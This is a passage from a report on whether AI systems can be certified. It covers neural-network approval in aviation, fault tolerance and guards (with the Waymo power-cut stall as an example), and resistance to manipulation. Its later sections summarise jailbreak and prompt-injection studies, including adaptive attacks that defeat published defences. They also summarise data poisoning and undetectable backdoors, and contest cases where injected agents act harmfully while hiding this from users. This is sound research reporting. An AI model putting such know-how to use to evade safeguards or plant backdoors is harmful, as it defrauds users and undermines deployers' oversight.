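The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. They recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle questions about novel designs. The agreement covers this function under several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of aircraft equipment, but doesn't cover neural networks in general. Collins still had to meet the usual level D requirements.

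### How could Collins rule out unintended behaviour?

Bezzecchi and colleagues do not describe how Collins ruled out unintended behaviour in this network, but the task is easier than usual because the conventional algorithm can supply the right answer for any set of inputs. Engineers can therefore compare the network with it as often as they like.

Suppose the calculation uses five inputs and the engineers try 20 values of each, across the range the aircraft could meet. That makes 3.2 million combinations. If the slow algorithm takes one second for each, a hundred computers can produce all the reference answers in about nine hours. A program can then list every case in which the network's answer differs from the reference by more than, say, 500 feet. The network could still misbehave between these grid points, but verification algorithms can bound its output there if somebody knows how quickly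 the correct answer changes.

Such checks can find real faults. Collins engineers used a verifier on a Boeing collision-avoidance network and found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, although it always turned away from one flying dangerously close in the same direction.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has defined unintended behaviour as the model's output when the input lies outside the operational domain. This definition also makes unintended behaviour easier to look for. For the cruise altitude function, ordinary software could compare each input with its permitted range and withhold the recommendation if one fell outside. But the definition is narrower than the everyday meaning. A bizarre answer to an ordinary input would count as an error in the model's intended behaviour. A £12,000 invoice is an ordinary input for the bank's agent, so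 splitting it into two payments would not count as unintended.

Darren Cofer, the Collins engineer among the three, has worked on this problem for years. Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists demonstrating the absence of unintended behaviour among the main challenges for safety-critical networks. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, also by Cofer, describes a flight demonstration that instead used other software to supervise a collision-avoidance network while it ran. Level D approval is possible without a general solution because little depends on the suggestions and the pilot can reject a bad one.

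### EASA's learning assurance

The FAA began with individual products and expects general standards to follow, whereas EASA began with general guidance. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA set out objectives for machine learning that assists people or works with them, but said the guidance was not yet definitive. EASA can still apply these objectives to individual projects through special conditions.

The central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the data and the training. The developer must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the network performs as required, and that it handles new or slightly altered inputs.

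Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. Applied to a function like the one from Collins, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The engineers set requirements, such as staying within 500 feet of the correct altitude throughout the operational domain.
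2. They decide what data this needs, collect them, check their quality, and divide them into sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
3. They train the network and freeze it.
4. They test the frozen network on data that it has not seen.
5. They convert it for the aircraft computer and check that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.
6. They install it in the larger system and test that system against its original requirements.

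Much of this evidence is again about process, but steps 4 to 6 produce direct evidence about the network's behaviour. EASA also expects the outputs to be explained well enough that engineers can investigate faults and pilots know when to rely on the advice.

One of the objectives calls for a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a network can perform on new data than on the data its developers used. A simple textbook version holds with 95% confidence:

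true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln N + 3) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples and N is the number of different networks that training could have produced. If each weight is a 32-bit number, every weight adds about 22 to ln N. For a network of 1,000 weights and a million examples, the margin is 10.5 percentage points. With a billion weights and the same number of examples, it is more than 10,000 percentage points, which is meaningless because error rates cannot exceed 100%. Researchers have tighter bounds, but this one shows why it is easier to make guarantees about a small network.

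Testing on data that the developers kept back gives a much better result. With a million such examples, the margin is 0.12 percentage points for a network of any size, because nobody used them to choose the weights. If the network makes no mistakes on them, the rule of three puts its error rate below three in a million.

Both calculations need independent, realistic examples, as the rule of three does, and they bound only the average error rate. Bezzecchi and colleagues say this evidence is meant to show that the model "will not fail under new inputs", but a bound on the average error rate cannot show that.

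EASA will initially accept only neural networks trained offline on labelled examples, and will not accept them in components at assurance level A or B. A developer also cannot claim a lower level for a network merely because it is one part of a larger system.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA describes it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. Comments closed in March 2026. EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

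A second proposal is meant to apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. Charlotte Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but EASA had not done so by September. In June, EASA (2026) released a third version of its concept paper for comment. This version adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

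The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly developing ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report (2026), issued that month, still listed the standard as under development.

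The first edition of the standard will cover only frozen networks trained on labelled examples, up to level C. It leaves out information security, which separate groups are studying. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives mid-2027 as the target for supporting information on how to use the standard.

The FAA's more basic concern is that ED-324 concentrates on the development process rather than the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for the deployed model and show that the system meets them. These requirements would cover such things as the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, how much its outputs change when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The working group replies in part that its draft is already performance-based, with thresholds for acceptable error. This is much like the disagreement over whether to audit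 a company or its AI, but here the regulator is asking for more evidence about the product.

It is unclear whether EASA has approved a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists its guidance, research and proposed rules but mentions no approved system. EASA could have approved one in a manufacturer's project without much publicity, though it would have had good reason to mention the approval in that paper. In the United States, an FAA report published in June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, though the research for it ended in September 2024.

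### Are the rules too cautious?

Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, argued at the same panel as Ford that certification cannot keep pace with technology if it depends on physical testing. He wants authorities to accept more evidence from simulation, and warned that otherwise "we constrain innovation before it can even prove its safety benefits". EASA itself accepts that some AI applications could make flying safer in ways that conventional methods cannot. Delaying their approval can therefore lead to accidents they could have prevented, such as a collision with an obstacle on a runway that a network would have spotted.

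EASA answers that the introduction of AI "cannot lower safety expectations". This is a strong reply where a network would replace something that already works. Software causes very few airliner accidents, so a replacement could cause ten times as many and still pass any affordable test. Simulation makes testing cheaper, but engineers are most likely to leave out the rarest situations.

The reply is weaker where the aircraft currently has no system for the task, as in a small aeroplane whose pilot finds other traffic only by eye. But the exclusion of levels A and B may not block many devices for these aircraft, because a device that adds a warning, and leaves the pilot no worse off if it stays silent, can often have a lower level. False warnings could be more serious than silence, particularly if they prompt a pilot to turn sharply.

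The group writing ED-324 includes manufacturers, and it has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B either, so the restriction does not come only from nervous regulators. A better complaint might be that Europe and the United States are asking for different evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that certifying a system twice could make some useful functions too expensive to develop.

### What the bank's agent lacks

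The cruise altitude function had several advantages that the bank's payments agent lacks:

| | Cruise altitude function | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Compact network | Language model, often with billions of weights |
| Stability | Frozen, and gives the same output for the same input | Replies can vary, and the supplier may replace the model |
| Inputs | Measurements with known ranges | Any text that anyone sends |
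| Right answer | An existing algorithm can calculate it | Records show the account number, but not whether the invoice is genuine |
| Final decision | Pilot | Usually the agent |
| Cost of a mistake | Probably some fuel | Money that the bank may never recover |
| Adversary | Nobody has much to gain | Fraudsters |

The bank could restore some of these conditions by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers and turning off the randomness in the model's replies, but it would then have to test each new version before switching. Aviation has not solved the problem of updates either. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation told the panel that "the next big question" is how to update a network safely without certifying it again in full.

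The bank could also have the agent only recommend payments and have a clerk approve each one. If each of the 10,000 daily emails led to a payment and each check took a minute, the bank would need about 21 clerks working eight-hour days. They would see so many correct payments that some would probably stop looking closely. EASA warns about this kind of over-trust and says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A pilot, by contrast, considers only a few cruise altitudes on a flight and can judge each one against the fuel gauge and the weather.

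The inputs are the hardest part to change. The bank could make suppliers enter every invoice in a form with fixed fields, which would give the agent a limited set of inputs and a list of valid account numbers. Then an ordinary program could make most of the payments, and the bank could certify that program instead of the agent.

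## Can resilience to faults and unfamiliar conditions be certified?

An ordinary program with known inputs is easier to certify than an AI agent, and engineers can take advantage of this even when they need the AI. They can let a neural network do the work and use a simple program to stop it when it goes wrong. How far this helps depends on which part of resilience they want to certify:

| Part of resilience | Example for the bank's agent | Accepted tests | Main gap |
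|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerating noise and faults | Reads a blurred invoice; copes when the payment system stops responding | Corruption benchmarks, fault injection | Cover only the disturbances that testers chose |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Notices an invoice unlike any in its tests | Research benchmarks, with no agreed pass mark | Nobody can sample from everything unfamiliar |
| Safe fallback | Holds the payment and passes it to a clerk | Ordinary software tests and proofs, if the fallback is conventional | The fallback may not be safe in every situation |
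| Recovery | Clears the backlog without paying anyone twice | Recovery drills | A real emergency may be larger than the drill |

### Causing faults on purpose

To test tolerance of noise, researchers corrupt a system's inputs in standard ways and measure how much its accuracy falls. ImageNet-C, a benchmark from 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and camera noise, to photographs at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time, labelled about 76% of the clean photographs correctly but only 39% of the corrupted ones. A certifier can repeat this test, but someone must still decide how much accuracy the system may lose. A system that passes may also fail under conditions the test doesn't include, such as a cracked lens.

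Fault injection means causing faults on purpose, for example by disconnecting a sensor, and checking how the system responds. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on electrical and electronic faults, includes it among its test methods. Suppose a delivery drone's position sensor fails once in 10,000 hours of flight. Engineers imitate 3,000 such failures, and the drone lands safely every time. By the rule of three, it mishandles fewer than one sensor failure in a thousand, so these failures should cause an accident less than once in 10 million hours. Showing this by waiting for the sensor to fail would take 30 million hours of flight.

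This result depends on knowing how often the sensor fails, and it covers only the kinds of failure that the engineers imitated. They will probably think of a sensor that stops working, but they could more easily overlook one that keeps reporting a position 40 metres off.

Recovery drills also cause a failure deliberately. EU law requires banks to test their plans for recovering from computer failures at least once a year. In such a test, a bank could cut the connection while its agent is making 500 payments, restore it an hour later, and count the missing or duplicated payments. An assessor can check the result exactly, because the bank knows which 500 payments it meant to make.

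### Guarding a neural network with a simpler program

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between avoiding faults, tolerating them, and recovering from the failures they cause. They think engineers cannot currently show that a neural network is nearly free of faults, so they recommend trusting it as little as possible. A guard made of ordinary software checks the network's behaviour while it runs. Engineers can examine the guard's design the way aviation authorities examine conventional aircraft software.

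One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that has to stay within a block of airspace. For the delivery drone, such a guard could work as follows:

1. Engineers define the boundary as a set of coordinates.
2. A conventional navigation system measures the drone's position and speed.
3. Several times a second, the guard calculates how far the drone would travel before it could stop.
4. If the drone is about to run out of room, the guard disconnects the neural network from the controls.
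5. A conventional fallback program stops the drone and flies it back to base.

Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the guard takes half a second to act, and the drone slows by 4 metres per second every second when braking. It travels 10 metres before it starts braking and 50 metres while braking. If the navigation system can be wrong by up to 5 metres, the guard must take over at least 65 metres from the boundary. At 30 metres per second, this distance rises to about 133 metres.

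If the network steers towards the boundary once every 100 hours, and the guard fails at most once in 100,000 such cases, the drone will leave its airspace at most once in ten million hours. The certifier has to examine the guard, the navigation system, the fallback and the switch between them, but needs to know very little about the network. The claim covers only the boundary, so the network could still fly the drone into a tree within its airspace.

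A guard like this works only if it can detect danger without relying on the network and the fallback can reach a safe state in time. The drone meets both conditions because its position is simple to measure and it can stop in mid-air.

A driverless car is harder to guard because the guard needs the positions of other road users, and finding them usually takes another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard using the same information would have had the same problem.

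Automatic braking based on simple radar avoids this dependence, but it helps mainly with collisions straight ahead, and one American study needed 37 categories to classify human drivers' accidents. Braking suddenly when nothing is wrong can also cause a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several layers, as in nuclear power stations, where a second system acts to keep the plant within safe limits before an emergency shutdown becomes necessary. A car's main network might classify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A second, more cautious network could change lanes early, so that the emergency brake is rarely needed.

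The second network makes the car safer, but it is hard to say by how much because the two networks may fail together, as separately written programs can. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a robotaxi from another company, Cruise, and the robotaxi then dragged them several yards. Two separately trained networks might both lack training examples of such an unusual event.

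### How well can software detect the unfamiliar?

Ordinary instruments can detect some unfamiliar conditions. A map and a satellite receiver can show that a car has left its permitted area, and a thermometer can show that the road may be icy. But no such instrument can detect an unusual accident scene or a new kind of invoice, so developers use software that scores how closely an input resembles the training data. Someone then sets the score below which the system stops and asks for help.

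These scores are often wrong. In 2024, Kai Xu and colleagues tested a detector for a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. It also accepted about 17% of pictures clearly different from the training categories, and about 60% of pictures from new categories that resembled the old ones.

Suppose the bank's detector had the worse of these error rates, and ten of the bank's 10,000 daily emails were unfamiliar. It would send about 500 ordinary emails and four unfamiliar ones to a clerk, and let the other six through. The bank could catch more unfamiliar emails with a stricter threshold, but the clerk would have to read many more ordinary ones.

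A better detector would make fewer of these errors, but a certifier would still struggle to measure them. Testers can measure how often a detector misses cracked lenses or handwritten invoices, but they can't draw a random sample from everything that might surprise the system. Bailey, at the University of Melbourne, describes a system's ability to recognise the limits of its competence as a very difficult area of research.

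Even a cautious response can rest on a misunderstanding. Flaherty's *Getting to trust AI* describes an autonomous Royal Navy vessel that stopped instantly in open water to avoid a helicopter that was about to cross its path at 100 knots, at a height of 100 feet. Stopping did no harm there, but a car that stops for no reason on a motorway is dangerous.

### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, including driverless cars. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* explains that two older standards are not enough for highly automated driving. ISO 26262 deals with hardware and software failures, and ISO 21448 deals with functions that fall short even when nothing has broken. The current edition of UL 4600, from UL (2023), assumes that the car operates without human supervision.

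Under UL 4600, the manufacturer prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* stresses that the standard concerns the quality of this argument and is not a test. "We're not standardizing the product," said Koopman.

A manufacturer might claim that its cars cope when traffic lights lose power. It would have to argue, with evidence for each point, that the cameras recognise a dark signal, that the car gives way correctly, and that somebody answers promptly if the car requests help. UL 4600 includes lists of hazards to consider, on topics such as data networks, emergency responders and conditions outside the operational domain. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that can show whether the argument still holds. A sensible indicator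 here would be how long cars wait for help.

An assessor can find a missing step in such an argument or reject weak evidence. But the manufacturer still has to estimate how many cars might need help at the same time, and the assessor has to notice if that estimate is too low.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but a car could also request confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

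In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the other cases. Waymo pointed out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. It suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m., nearly an hour after requests began to far exceed their usual number.

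*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city accepts that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but it thinks its records leave out many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down.

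To illustrate the backlog with invented numbers, suppose ten employees each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If the cars send 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long. If they send 25, the queue grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes. A test of one car at one dark junction, with an employee free to answer, would not reveal the backlog.

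Koopman called the stall an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Koopman and Widen (2024) had already pointed out that a robotaxi that stops to avoid a crash can increase the risk to other people by blocking emergency vehicles. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a single car on a quiet street, but a poor one for hundreds of cars in a city where firefighters are trying to get through. Stanford CIS also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent. A certificate would therefore have to cover the whole service, including the fleet, the remote staff and the hotline.

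Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask for help less often. Fewer requests should shorten the queue but also mean fewer human checks, so the safety case would need stronger evidence that the cars can judge dark junctions by themselves. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 but declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for its fleet. An outside assessor would need both figures.

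### How the regulators responded

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that make parts of resilience easier to check. Manufacturers must prepare a structured safety case, answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. They must also report cars that become immobilised. An inspector can check the time limits, but a test call on an ordinary day would not show how the hotline copes with a disaster. San Francisco had asked the state to make companies test their emergency plans in joint exercises, including some on the road, but the DMV's announcement does not mention such exercises.

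In May 2026 the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo how it would protect passengers and the public during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams and procedures, and the commission approved an expansion of the service in August. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that commission staff checked whether the company's passenger safety plan met the requirements. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the power cut, but the staff replied that the DMV was responsible for determining whether the cars could operate safely on public roads. The commission's approval therefore rested mainly on a review of a written plan.

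Other disturbances soon caused similar trouble. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco. In November, Waymo paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Better handling of dark traffic lights would not have prevented either problem. Waymo's low crash rate also does not establish that the fleet can keep out of the way in an emergency.

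### A sepsis model in a different hospital

A system can also fail in unfamiliar conditions without stopping or reporting a fault. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, offered a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time.

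In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 63%. At the threshold they examined, it raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the move to a new hospital may explain only part of the drop.

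The model's surroundings also changed when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Its daily alerts at 24 American hospitals rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital turned the model off that April. This was a good fallback because doctors could still diagnose sepsis as they had before, but it depended on staff noticing the extra alerts. It is harder to notice when a model raises too few alerts, because nobody sees the missing ones.

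These results describe an old version of the model, which Epic revised in 2022. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. A 2024 study of the original model, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, suggests why local training might help. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, the model ranked patients correctly just 53% of the time. It had probably learned partly from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and those signs depend on how a hospital works. Local training reduces this problem, but it gives each hospital a different version of the model, and each version needs its own evidence.

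### Inside and outside the operational domain

Within a stated operational domain, a certifier can confirm that a system tolerates a list of faults at a measured rate, that a conventional guard enforces a limit, and that the service recovers from a disruption of a given size. The certifier can confirm much less about the system's ability to detect that it has left the domain, unless ordinary instruments can detect the change.

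California's latest restriction on Waymo shows the difference. From 11 November 2026, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reported. Earlier restrictions and corrective measures, which followed similar incidents in May, had not solved the problem. A car can avoid freeways using only a map, whereas it has to recognise cones, signs and workers to avoid a construction zone. Waymo said that the latest incidents involved no collisions or injuries, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, and it also restricted freeway driving in other states while it reviewed its performance.

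The claim does not cover conditions outside the domain, because nobody has gathered evidence there. The system may still work well, but the certifier has no failure rate to quote. This gap can largely determine the overall failure rate that can be claimed, much as doubt about a proof's world model can limit what the proof establishes. If a car spends one hour in 10,000 outside its domain without detecting it, a cautious assessor has to allow for about one failure in 10,000 hours, however well the car drives inside the domain.

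The domain has to be defined by more than weather and geography. On the day of the power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars were on familiar streets and each could usually handle a dark traffic light, but so many needed help at the same time that the service was overwhelmed. A useful certificate would therefore state the largest fleet, the smallest remote staff and the most widespread power cut for which the company had demonstrated recovery. A certificate based on a demonstration with 800 cars would not apply once the company put 1,600 on the same streets.

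## Can resistance to deliberate manipulation be certified?

Unlike a power cut, an attacker looks for the weakest point and tries again after each failure. The threat model in a certificate depends on which of three main routes the attacker takes:

| Route | Attacker | Claim a certificate would have to make |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted requests | A user, who can write anything and sees the replies | "No user can get another customer's data out of the bank's assistant" |
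| Prompt injection | An outsider, who controls an email, web page or file that the system reads | "No email can make the agent pay an account outside the bank's records" |
| Tampering with training | Someone who supplies training data, or the company that trains the model | "No hidden trigger changes what the model does" |

One counterexample refutes any of these claims, and no number of failed attacks proves it.

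### Requests from users

The bank can enforce the first claim without relying on the model. If the assistant's database connection returns only the records of the customer who has logged in, no prompt can extract anyone else's. But restricting access to records doesn't help when the model itself contains the dangerous information, such as how to write malware. The developer then has to either train the model to refuse or filter its answers.

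Recent models refuse most such requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. All three models resisted most attacks, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. Disguising a request in a fixed way hardly ever worked. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to such attacks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

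These improvements reduce a rate that is not yet close to zero, even for undisguised requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports tests in which the company made 61 malicious coding requests ten times each. The model refused 90.3% of these attempts without the additional safeguards that a product may have.

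### Why a fixed set of attacks proves little

Developers often test a defence on a published collection of attacks. A defence can pass by recognising those attacks, but a real attacker has no reason to use them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how misleading such tests can be. It examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The study used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. Some came from automated searches with plenty of computing power, and others from an online contest with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

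Four kinds of defence failed. Two defences that add wording to the model's instructions let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist known attacks, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. The best of four filters for detecting malicious text let through 71%. MELON relies on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the check and 95% with it. In a selected set of cases, the human participants together found a successful attack every time, while the automated search did so 69% of the time.

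These percentages overstate what an ordinary fraudster could do. The automated attackers could sometimes see a filter's confidence score, for example, and the researchers deliberately did not limit the attackers' computing power much. But a bank can't count on keeping its defences secret, because a criminal may be able to buy the same filter and practise on it in private.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove that a defence is robust, only fail to break it. If a certifier publishes its test attacks, developers can train on them, but if it keeps them secret, outsiders can't check whether the test was any good.

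### A contest with 272,000 attempts

Public contests show better what determined people can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with several developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in 41 scenarios such as sorting email or reviewing code. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it.

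Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants did not seem to be running out of ideas when the contest closed.

The researchers then took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on the others. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. But none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A certifier that built its test suite from attacks on weak models could therefore give Opus 4.5 a perfect score. General ability is also a poor substitute for testing, since its link to resistance in the contest was weak and statistically insignificant.

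The participants had advantages over real attackers, because they could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. This is reasonable for attackers of similar skill, but more skilled attackers could exceed that bound.

A similar challenge in spring 2025 tested 22 models, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Gray Swan now repeats its prompt injection contest regularly, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

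### One model, five results

Gray Swan also turns successful attacks from its contests into a benchmark. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that attackers had a success rate against Fable 5.1 of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The best result from another developer was 9.2% after 15. Other tests of Fable 5.1 gave very different figures:

| Test | Successful attempts | With safeguards against injection | Scenarios broken despite the safeguards |
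|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of contest attacks | 0.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Coding, automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Using a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The two coding tests used the same model and the same 40 scenarios, but one used a stronger attacker, whose success rate was six times higher. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistic because it had trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The zero result for browsing also calls for caution, because those attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

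In the coding tests, attacks succeeded only when Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1, which happens when a filter flags a request as possible hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter redirected about 64% of requests. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826, and none of those attacks succeeded, though they may have been easier to resist. A certificate for Fable 5.1 alone could therefore report no successful attacks even though the product customers use failed more than half the time. The certificate would have to name the filters and the fallback model as part of the certified system.

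Results on the benchmark also go out of date quickly. The technology site The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% when Anthropic released the model. In the September document it was 4.8%. Gray Swan had meanwhile changed the set of attacks, and some requests now went to a fallback model, so either change could explain the rise. New versions of the products also follow quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, ten weeks after the results for Fable 5.1.

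### How a low rate adds up

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1% per attempt, the chance is still about 9.5%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. In The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate for strong attacks was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The gap is probably because the model resists in some situations whatever the attacker tries. In an extreme case, attacks might never work in nine scenarios out of ten and work 10% of the time in the tenth. The average success rate would then be 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker would have succeeded in only about 10% of scenarios.

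A certificate should state the attack success rate, the number of attempts and the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through its screen, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

The bank can reduce the number of attempts by suspending automatic payments after a suspicious email. If the fraudster gets only five independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 4.9%. But the fraudster can also send one email to each of 100 banks that use the same model. No single bank would see repeated attempts, and an email that works at one bank may well work at many others.

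### Tampering with the training data

Back doors are harder to test for because the model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where almost anyone can publish.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. In that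 case, the number of poisoned documents would have had to grow about 43-fold between the smallest and largest datasets.

In the main experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish, which is much less useful to a criminal than a redirected payment. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights, and the number could start to rise at larger sizes. Still, the result removes the main reason for thinking that size alone protects a model.

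*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason to doubt that inspectors can find every back door. The attacker in this case trains the model, and could be a contractor building a credit-scoring classifier for a bank. The paper proves that the contractor can give any such classifier a back door that nobody can find by querying it. The back door responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find a trigger by testing. At a typical security level, that could take about 2¹²⁸ guesses, or 10¹⁹ years at a trillion guesses a second.

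The paper also considers an inspector who can read all the weights and training data. For certain algorithms that learn from randomly chosen features, the contractor can use the prescribed algorithm and data and still hide a back door by tampering with the random numbers used in training.

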